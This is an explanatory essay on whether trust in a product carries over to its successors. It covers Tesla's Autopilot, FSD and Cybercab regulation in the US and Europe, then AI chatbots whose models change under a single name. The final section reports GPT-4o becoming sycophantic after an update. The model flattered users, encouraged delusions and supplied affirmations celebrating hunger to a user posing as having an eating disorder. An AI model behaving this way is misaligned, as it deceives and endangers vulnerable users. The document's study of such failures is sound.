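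When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency thought the name Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla's marketing may have contributed. Paul, in *Tesla’s latest Autopilot recall update affects nearly every vehicle in the US*, describes a demonstration video on the company's website whose caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". Owners who believed this would have been trusting a product Tesla had not yet sold them. When California accused the company of making misleading claims about Autopilot, its lawyers argued that the right to free speech protected the claims.

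Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, according to Digital Dealer, but agreed to a recall. On 12 December 2023 it filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, to be remedied by a software update. Tesla enlarged the warnings on some models and made the attention checks stricter just after a driver turned Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access for a week. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the vehicles had received the remedy by the end of 2025.

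That is nearly 99%, but updating a car doesn't necessarily make its driver more attentive. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the types already under investigation, all in cars with the new software. Without knowing how far the updated cars had driven, nobody can tell from this count whether the crash rate had fallen.

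NHTSA also had more specific doubts. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in how the warnings began. One part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could switch it on or off while driving. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) adds that Tesla had changed another part after releasing it, and had issued further updates outside the recall that were aimed at some of the same crashes. The agency asked for each car's software version and Tesla's reasons for every relevant change. If a regulator has to ask for this information, ordinary owners have little chance of knowing which version their experience applies to. The inquiry appears to still be open.

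### Full Self-Driving on city streets

In its Autopilot review, NHTSA also counted 15 crashes involving the test version of FSD up to August 2022 and 60 over the following year, one of them fatal. Tesla opened FSD to all paying owners during that year. Because many more people were using it, the counts don't show whether the software had become more dangerous.

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect that glare or something in the air was impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

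Tesla had started in mid-2021 to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. Miles driven with radar were therefore doubtful evidence of how the camera-only cars would perform in these conditions, even if the product kept its name.

According to Tesla's own analysis, an improved warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company announced in April 2025 that a new way of reading the cameras' signals had eliminated the problem with glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it. Gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026).

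A separate NHTSA investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (October 2025), covers 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The reports mostly describe cars driving through red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Motorway driving could hardly have revealed these faults, because motorways have no traffic lights and usually have a barrier between the two directions. Some cars also went straight on from turn-only lanes, a fault that Tesla's 2023 recall of FSD was meant to fix.

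City driving may also make supervision less effective. A driver on a motorway may have several seconds to notice a lorry across the road, but a driver waiting at a red light has much less time to react if the car suddenly pulls out into crossing traffic, as appears to have happened in some of these cases. NHTSA is examining whether drivers received enough warning to intervene. If attentive drivers could not have prevented the crashes, it would be wrong to blame their trust in FSD.

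Tesla describes FSD as partial automation that requires a fully attentive driver. It has also addressed the problem at a junction in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the incidents took place. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla asked for more time to respond, explaining that it was answering three large requests at once and still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA granted a further extension in March (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026), and the investigation appears to remain open.

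Other investigations have ended better for Tesla. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of a feature that moves a parked car by remote control. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports roughly 100 crashes and no injuries among nearly 2.6 million vehicles. NHTSA also closed an investigation of sudden braking because the demonstrated hazard was low, but noted that it had not ruled out a defect.

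Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three further fatal crashes in federal records. Redactions make it hard for the public to learn what happened.

### What Tesla's safety comparisons measure

Tesla's main statistical defence is that its cars crash less often when driver assistance is on. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash every 7.08 million miles with Autopilot and one every 1.29 million miles in Teslas without it. Its figure for all American drivers was one every 702,000 miles. By that comparison, a driver using Autopilot is about ten times as safe as the average American driver.

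Much of this difference may come from the definition of a crash. NHTSA notes that Tesla's rates typically count crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. If the American average includes every police-recorded crash, the average for airbag crashes alone would be one every 3.9 million miles, and Tesla's advantage would fall from tenfold to less than twofold. This correction is probably too large, because belt tensioners can fire when airbags don't.

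Tesla may also be unaware of some crashes. Its cars report crashes over the mobile network, but the reports don't get through if there is no signal or the impact breaks the antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no such report from the car. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla appeared to have submitted late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and, according to NHTSA (2025), said it had fixed the problem.

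Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids the difference in definitions, but Autopilot and manual miles may still be driven on different roads. Suppose, as an invented example, that Teslas crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 20% of manual miles are on motorways, Teslas will crash once every 3.1 million miles with Autopilot and once every 1.2 million without it. Autopilot will then look 2.6 times as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

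The drivers and cars differ too. The national average includes teenagers and people in old cars with few safety features, whereas many Teslas are fairly new. The same owner may also use Autopilot on an easy trip and turn it off in snow, so the hardest miles count as manual driving.

Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. This rule stops Tesla from blaming a driver who grabs the wheel at the last moment. But the crash count doesn't show how many crashes drivers prevented. When an owner steers a car back from an oncoming lane, the trip adds to Autopilot's safe miles.

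In November 2025 Tesla began publishing similar figures for FSD, reporting about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. These figures include city driving, so they are more relevant to the taxis than the Autopilot figures are. At best, they could show that people drive more safely with FSD than without it. That would be a good reason for an owner to use it, but the same software could crash many times more often without a supervising driver, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

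### Taxis without a driver

Tesla's first taxis in Austin were ordinary Model Y cars. They carried invited passengers and an observer, who usually sat in the front passenger seat and could intervene in an emergency, but less easily than a driver with a wheel and pedals. Tesla later removed the observers from some cars, and on 3 September 2026 it began offering rides in the Cybercab.

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and Tesla did so for the Cybercab. NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how much Tesla relied on its decision that some standards did not apply to the car.

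The agency then ordered the company to defend its certification under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reports that $139 million was at stake. Tesla had until 30 October to answer, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and the audit appears to still be open.

Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, instead petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Zoox had also once certified its own vehicle and faced a review (ABC News, 2026, *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles*).

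Even if Tesla's certification is sound, passengers will learn little from it about how well the Cybercab drives. The federal standards cover the vehicle and its equipment, such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection, so a car could meet all of them and still run a red light.

A petition that reached NHTSA on 23 September alleges that Tesla's taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence consists of three videos. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The allegations are unproven, and they deserve attention mainly because a Cybercab passenger has no brake pedal and so can't slow the car when it misses a school sign,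 as a private FSD owner can.

NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 taxis, but far fewer may be carrying passengers. According to Lambert, volunteers who track the fleet had counted only a few dozen active cars in three Texas cities as of June. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that Tesla sent out dozens of Cybercabs at the launch.

If each taxi drove 100 miles a day, fifty taxis would need 150 years to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death, and even a thousand would need about seven and a half years.

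### Did trust carry over?

Tesla made it easy for unwarranted trust to carry over. Owners received new abilities in a familiar car from a familiar company, and the public evidence for each step came mostly from easier roads or from cars supervised by a human. NHTSA's crash review is also strong evidence that some drivers relied on Autopilot more than its abilities justified.

It is much harder to show that trust carried over from one step to the next. Unwarranted carry-over would mean, for example, that owners relied on FSD in the city because Autopilot had worked well for them on the motorway. Dikmen and Burns ran their survey four years before the city version existed, and the IIHS studies followed people getting used to a single system. NHTSA did not compare the drivers in FSD crashes by how long they had used Autopilot. Some of those drivers may never have used it, and others may simply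 have been tired or distracted.

The millions of vehicles in the FSD investigations are cars that have had the software, some only for a free trial. Their owners may seldom turn it on, so the count doesn't measure trust either.

The closest evidence of carry-over comes from Autopilot itself. NHTSA was concerned that people used it in places Tesla had not designed it for, and part of the 2023 remedy dealt with its use away from motorways. Some of these drivers may have carried their trust from one kind of road to another before Tesla offered them a successor. But they may instead have assumed that Autopilot was suitable for any road where the car let them turn it on.

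Federal regulators, at least, did not extend their trust to the Cybercab, since they opened an audit on its first day. Their doubts did not delay the launch, because Tesla needed no federal approval for its driving software. In the Netherlands, by contrast, Tesla had to get approval before owners could use FSD.

Tesla's history therefore shows that trust could have carried over without good grounds, but not that it did. The gradual release of FSD would have allowed a much better test, because between 2020 and 2022 some owners gained city driving while others with the same cars were still waiting. Researchers could have measured both groups' trust and attention before and after the first group received it, and checked whether the owners most confident in Autopilot were the quickest to stop watching the road in the city.

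## How did European regulators judge expanded driver assistance?

Tesla could add city driving to its American cars without federal permission. In Europe it needed an authority's approval before owners could use the feature, so regulators there had to decide how much the system's existing record should count.

### Approval before sale

European countries use a procedure called type approval. A carmaker submits an example of a new vehicle or component with documents describing it, and a public authority checks whether it meets the rules. The approval then covers every copy the company builds. Normally, approval in one EU country is valid in all of them. The Dutch authority, RDW, grants about 50,000 approvals a year, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

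American carmakers instead certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them afterwards, as it is doing with the Cybercab. Type approval gives buyers an independent judgement before launch, but it suits products that stay the same after testing, such as brakes. A driver-assistance system may change several times within months of passing its tests.

### How the rules let a system do more

European countries write many of their vehicle rules with other countries, such as Japan, in a United Nations forum. In 2020 the forum adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over. At first the car could drive itself only up to 60 km/h, on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. In practice this meant motorway traffic jams. In June 2022 the forum raised the limit to 130 km/h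 and allowed automatic lane changes, effective January 2023.

A car needs about 4.7 times as much distance to brake from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h. The forum can't have relied much on experience with the slower systems when it raised the limit from 60 to 130 km/h. Honda had leased about 100 cars with such a system in Japan, and Mercedes-Benz had been selling its version in Germany for about a month. Each carmaker still had to get a faster version approved before its cars could use the higher limit. Mercedes obtained approval for 95 km/h in December 2024, three years after its first approval for 60 km/h.

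Regulation 156 governs software updates. A carmaker must have a process for managing updates, which an authority audits, and must check whether each update affects anything already approved. If it does, the carmaker must return to the authority that granted the approval, which decides whether to amend the documents, extend the approval after further tests or require a new one. The carmaker must also tell owners what an update is for and which functions it changes before the car installs it, so approved functions should not change without their knowledge.

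These rules are more lenient than the "proven in use" conditions for industrial software, under which even a one-line correction starts a new record. They also leave the first judgement of a change to the manufacturer, which is easy for a change to the radio but harder for a neural-network driving system, because retraining it to handle roundabouts better could also change what it does at traffic lights.

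Regulation 171, which the forum adopted in 2024, covers driver control assistance systems. These steer, brake and accelerate while the driver keeps watching the road. EU rules currently allow hands-free systems of this kind only on motorways, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. Tesla wanted to offer hands-free driving in cities as well.

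### The Dutch approval

RDW had approved an earlier Tesla system, Autopilot, for Europe in 2015, in a process that Swedish officials later said relied on a legal loophole (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). Tesla approached RDW about FSD in late 2024, and on 10 April 2026 RDW approved FSD Supervised, the European version, for use in the Netherlands.

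Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it at once. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free. If a driver keeps ignoring warnings, the system becomes unavailable for a while.

Electrek (2026) reported that the approval fell under Regulation 171, but the system doesn't fully comply with that regulation. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the EU is reviewing the system under Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which allows an exemption for new technology if it offers equivalent safety. Such an approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other countries may recognise it, and all member states then vote on whether to extend it across the EU. According to RDW, Ford used the same article for BlueCruise, its hands-free system for motorways.

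Article 39 therefore requires something like a no-worse claim. In April RDW called Tesla's system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June RDW was calling it "at least as safe", a change Reuters pointed out. Both times RDW gave continuous and strict monitoring of the driver as the reason, and it published no data to support either claim.

The weaker claim is easier to defend but ambiguous. The other hands-free systems that RDW mentions, from Ford and BMW, work on motorways. RDW might mean that Tesla's system is as safe as those systems on motorways, or that it is as safe in cities as they are on motorways. The second interpretation would need much more evidence.

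RDW says it carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and that testing took over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD Supervised. It compared Tesla's test cars with the newest Teslas without FSD, which avoids comparing new cars with old ones. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected the data and had its own experts review the statistics. Its explanation leaves out who drove the test cars and which outcomes it compared.

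The testing was serious, but 1.8 million kilometres is too short a distance for crash counts to show much. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply that a company would need about 6.3 million kilometres without a reported injury to show that its cars injure people no more often than American drivers do. RDW's confidence must therefore have come mostly from how the cars behaved in tests.

RDW had approved version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026), but Tesla was already preparing a successor. The day before the announcement, Musk had promised that version 15 would "far exceed human levels of safety", even without supervision. He said its model had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as its predecessor. If Tesla brings that version to Europe, someone will have to decide how much of RDW's 18 months of work still applies to it.

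### How much did American evidence count?

RDW's official position is that it gave American evidence very little weight. It says European and American cars run different software with different functions, and that the two versions of FSD are "NOT comparable".

Tesla nonetheless gave regulators its American statistics. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes a November 2024 letter in which Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report and wrote that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla manager sent Swedish regulators slides claiming that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. According to the slides, FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries.

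Researchers told Reuters that these totals are based on FSD-equipped Teslas replacing every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles, and on each Tesla being at least seven times as safe as the vehicle it replaces. That sevenfold advantage depends on the mismatched definitions of a crash described earlier. Ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted called the data misleading marketing, according to Gore-Langton.

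RDW replied that Tesla had not misled it. The regulator had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also tested the system independently, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause the approval and told parliament that the disputed statistics "played no part" in RDW's assessment.

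Norway's road authority has reviewed data from the Dutch assessment and told Reuters that they differ from the figures on Tesla's website. It has also told drivers that Tesla's figures make the cars look safer than the data under review do. This suggests that RDW did have separate evidence, though that evidence may be less favorable to Tesla than the advertised figures.

The American figures may have had more influence elsewhere. A Greek regulator explained the country's aim to approve FSD by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry wouldn't tell Reuters whether the regulator meant Tesla's report. Tesla owners in Norway quoted the report when they wrote to regulators, and one argued that FSD could cut accidents by up to 90%.

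Regulators can reasonably give weight to American failures even if the American and European versions are too different for American successes to count. Before relying on a low crash rate from the American version, they would need to show that the software, roads and drivers are similar enough for the rate to apply. But they can take a fault seriously, and test for it, as long as they have reason to think the European version might share it.

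The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation based in Brussels, asked RDW about this six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked whether RDW had known about the American investigations into the system's behaviour at red lights and in poor visibility, and what Tesla had changed in the European version to address those problems. A public answer would have helped people judge how different the two versions are.

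### Pressure and secrecy

In October, Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters report, drew on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. Tesla had repeatedly tried to scale back the Dutch review and pushed, with some success, to set the terms and methods of testing. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Tesla also objected to a €365,000 bill.

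RDW's staff often replied by stressing "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW said it assesses all manufacturers independently and that contact with them is routine. Some of this contact is unavoidable, since only Tesla could explain how its system works. But a company that helps choose the tests can steer them towards what its product does well, even if the regulator runs every test honestly.

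Reuters also asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine a European study that Tesla says it shared with regulators in April. Tesla compared its own engineering drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving across Europe. The FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted behaviours such as honking, hard braking, sharp cornering and failing to indicate. The researchers thought hard braking was a better sign of danger than honking or failing to indicate, but said its relationship to crash rates is not well established. They found no evidence in the study for Tesla's claim that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

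The choice of drivers is also a problem. A professional who knows the system's weaknesses can take over early, before the car brakes hard or swerves, so the drivers' skill could have made FSD look better in the study than it was.

Outsiders can't tell how far RDW's own evidence avoids these problems, because RDW has kept it secret. The agency says the law requires it to protect manufacturers' confidential information. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." In April 2025 a Tesla employee had asked for confirmation that RDW would "never" release a particular document. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped to draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters that he saw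 no reason why the tests and results couldn't be public.

Other regulators received some of the test information, but many relied heavily on the Dutch work, so recognition by a dozen countries does not amount to a dozen independent assessments. Tesla encouraged this reliance by asking Estonia and Finland to recognise the Dutch approval and by lobbying Sweden four days after the announcement, before regulators had seen any documentation.

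Nordic officials had mixed views of the system. A Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, and others asked how the system would handle moose. But a Danish regulator thought the cars performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour. Finland's transport agency said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted whether drivers could safely take over if it suddenly made a mistake.

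### The November changes

Regulators objected most persistently to speeding. Drivers could set the system to exceed the limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. A Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed speeding at all. France said in July that it would not approve the system in its current form, because of speeding and weak checks on drivers' attention.

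On 3 November, RDW said it had approved changes that Tesla had requested, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The system may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, so it can drive at up to 55 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h. Jakobi adds that this margin resets to zero whenever the car starts, that warnings about inattention come earlier, and that drivers must hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h.

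A cap of 10% above the speed limit helps only if the car reads the limit correctly. A Belgian safety group found in September that the system often misreads speed limits, Claims Journal reported. A car that misread a 50 km/h limit as 70 km/h could drive at 77 km/h under the cap.

Tesla also renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reports that, according to RDW, Tesla did this on its own initiative. The new name should give buyers a more accurate idea of what the system does, but owners who learned to trust "Full Self-Driving" may keep their old expectations.

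These changes restrict the system, so the earlier record should carry over fairly well. A car that drove safely with a 50% margin will probably be no less safe with a 10% margin, as long as Tesla changed nothing else that matters.

### Before the December vote

As of 6 December 2026, the EU had not decided whether to approve the system. A committee of member states may vote on 15 December, after a postponement that Reuters reported in November. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The system is already legal in the Netherlands and about a dozen other EU countries, but not in Germany. According to Jakobi, these national approvals will lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

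Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France now plans to vote for authorization. The transport minister announced this on 4 December, after Tesla had tightened its checks on drivers and cut the speed margin. France had said in September that it would run its own tests. It has also asked for closer monitoring once the system reaches French roads.

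RDW says that since April it has recorded no relevant incidents that required it to intervene. It receives monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. As NodoZone points out, the lack of such incidents doesn't mean that the system made no errors or that drivers never had to take over. RDW has not published how often drivers took over.

In June RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres without any relevant incidents. If the system was on for the whole distance and RDW would have heard of every such incident, it can be 95% confident that such incidents happen no more than about once every 8 million kilometres. But RDW's wording leaves it unclear whether the system was always on. The distance is also only about a twentieth of what Kalra and Paddock's method requires to show that a system's death rate is no higher than the average on American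 roads. Dutch roads are safer, so the requirement there would be higher.

Each car had driven an average of only 600 kilometres. Drivers may well still have been cautious at that point, since in the Volvo trial described earlier, attention declined over several weeks. Part of the record also comes from software that predates the November changes. According to Jakobi, a letter from the European Commission indicates that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. The version that reaches other countries may therefore have very little record of its own.

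ETSC wanted countries to wait for real-world evidence from Dutch roads. It argued in a letter to transport ministers that RDW must show that the system improves safety and introduces no new risks. It cited research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes that compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking don't already prevent. If that is right, comparing the system with "other driver assistance systems" sets a low standard, because those systems may offer convenience but no extra safety.

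ETSC (2026) also asks who would investigate a serious crash. Europe has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent American crash investigator, and ETSC says it is unclear whether countries would hear about a crash in another country. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the safety reports for countries that adopt its approval. RDW replied that if something happened in such a country, it would contact the authorities there to discuss it.

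## What happens when the model behind an AI product is replaced?

Tesla must go back to RDW if an update affects anything already approved, but a company that runs a chatbot can usually change its model overnight. The chatbot's name may stay the same, so users may not know that their past experience was with a different model.

### One name, many models

A company can change each part of a chatbot separately, and the most important part is the model. Businesses that build on the company's models reach them through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs, and name the model they want in each request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that some names are aliases, which the company can point to an updated version without changing the name. Other names refer to dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay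 the same.

A chatbot may also have a router, which sends different requests to different models, and a system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Separate filters screen requests and answers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch since February.

| What the company changes | Can a chatbot user see or refuse it? | Can a business using the API? |
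|---|---|---|
| The model behind an alias | Often can't see it; can refuse only while the menu offers an older model | Can avoid it by naming a dated snapshot, until the provider retires it |
| The router | May see which model answered; can sometimes choose one | Can usually avoid it by naming a model |
| The system prompt | Usually neither | Writes its own instructions, but may not know what the provider adds |
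| Safety filters | Sees a blocked answer at most; can't refuse | Mostly the same |

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same model behaves alike on ChatGPT's website and through the API. Another AI model played a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o flattered the user, encouraged delusions or otherwise behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. OpenAI offers the API model names used in the study specifically for testing how the website's models behave, so a business could easily have assumed that its staff's experience with ChatGPT also applied to the API.

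They also found a large change in behaviour under a single model name. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the API, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, which suggests that the testing method didn't cause the difference. A business that rejected GPT-5 because of the August results would have had an outdated picture of it by October.

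### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two dated snapshots of GPT-4, released three months apart.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing extra text around it | 52% | 70% |
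| Answering medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answering multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Giving an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |

The code results show that an update can improve a model and still break a product that uses it. The June version solved more of the problems, but although the instructions were to return only code, it added formatting marks that looked tidy on a screen and stopped the code from running. A program that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have failed most of the time after the update.

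Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured behaviour rather than capability. They argued that a model acquires its abilities in a long first stage of training, and that cheaper later training changes which of them it displays. That distinction is less clear now that developers also use later training to add abilities.

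Their more specific objection was that the prime-number test at first used only primes. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in guessing looked like a collapse in ability. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30 and found that both versions were equally bad at the task overall.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the drop in the table remained. Both findings can be right. About 95% of composites in the range they used have a factor below 30, and the March version could recognise easy ones, such as even numbers. The later version had probably lost this modest skill, which users could still have wanted.

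For users, lost ability and changed behaviour can have much the same effect. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that instructions that took a lot of work to write may stop working after an update, even if new instructions would bring the ability back. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general. A model that refuses to give opinions is worse for simulating a survey, but arguably better for everyone else.

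A model's answers can also vary when the model hasn't changed. When the researchers ran the March version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of its answers to the survey questions differed between runs. For the June version, 7.0% did. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, well above the variation within either one. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises this study and later ones for not stating the smallest change they could detect.

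### Newer models that fail where older ones succeeded

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab looked for regressions in grading how well a passage answers a search query, a job that companies increasingly give to language models. They kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model, and compared its grades with human grades on a scale from 0 to 3.

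With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut the share of correct grades from about 58% to 37%. Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0%, which they describe as the share of the older model's correct grades that the newer one got wrong. But that would lower the share of correct grades by at most 16 percentage points, and it fell by 21. The figure makes sense as a share of all grades, in which case the newer model got nearly half of the older model's correct grades wrong.

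The same update slightly raised accuracy with a second set of instructions, which broke the job into steps. So a customer could have found GPT-5 Mini better or worse than its predecessor depending on how they wrote their request. The move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash caused far fewer regressions, affecting 2.3% of all grades with the first set of instructions.

Some of the "wrong" grades may have been defensible, since relevance is partly a matter of judgement, but others were clear errors. In 18.3% of the Gemini Flash family's regressions with the step-by-step instructions, the model reasoned soundly and then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning.

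Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found regressions even when average accuracy clearly rose. They studied five updates to small open models, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of short programming problems, each old model had solved between 43 and 125, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those. In another test, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

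They then looked for signs that could show which answers an update had made worse. The new model's confidence was a fairly good guide on multiple-choice questions, but less reliable on harder mathematics and code. No sign worked best in every case. A user therefore can't count on a new model to sound unsure about what it has become worse at.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. It finished rolling out another change on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

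OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including ones to make better use of memory, recent data and users' feedback. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those that had earned a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

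Before launch, the update did well in tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. Its safety checks mostly dealt with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against good results in all its other tests. It went ahead with the launch and later called this the wrong decision.

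Flattery makes people rate a model more highly, so testing the update on more users would not have solved the problem. Trust won by flattery is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, and a company that judges a successor by how much people like it will tend to miss this kind of fault.

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but users noticed. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the controversy that followed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. People in the face-recognition experiment couldn't tell when their model had changed, but excessive praise is visible in a single reply. Users might have taken much longer to notice if the model had become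 slightly worse at reading contracts.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025), and OpenAI published the fuller account three days later.

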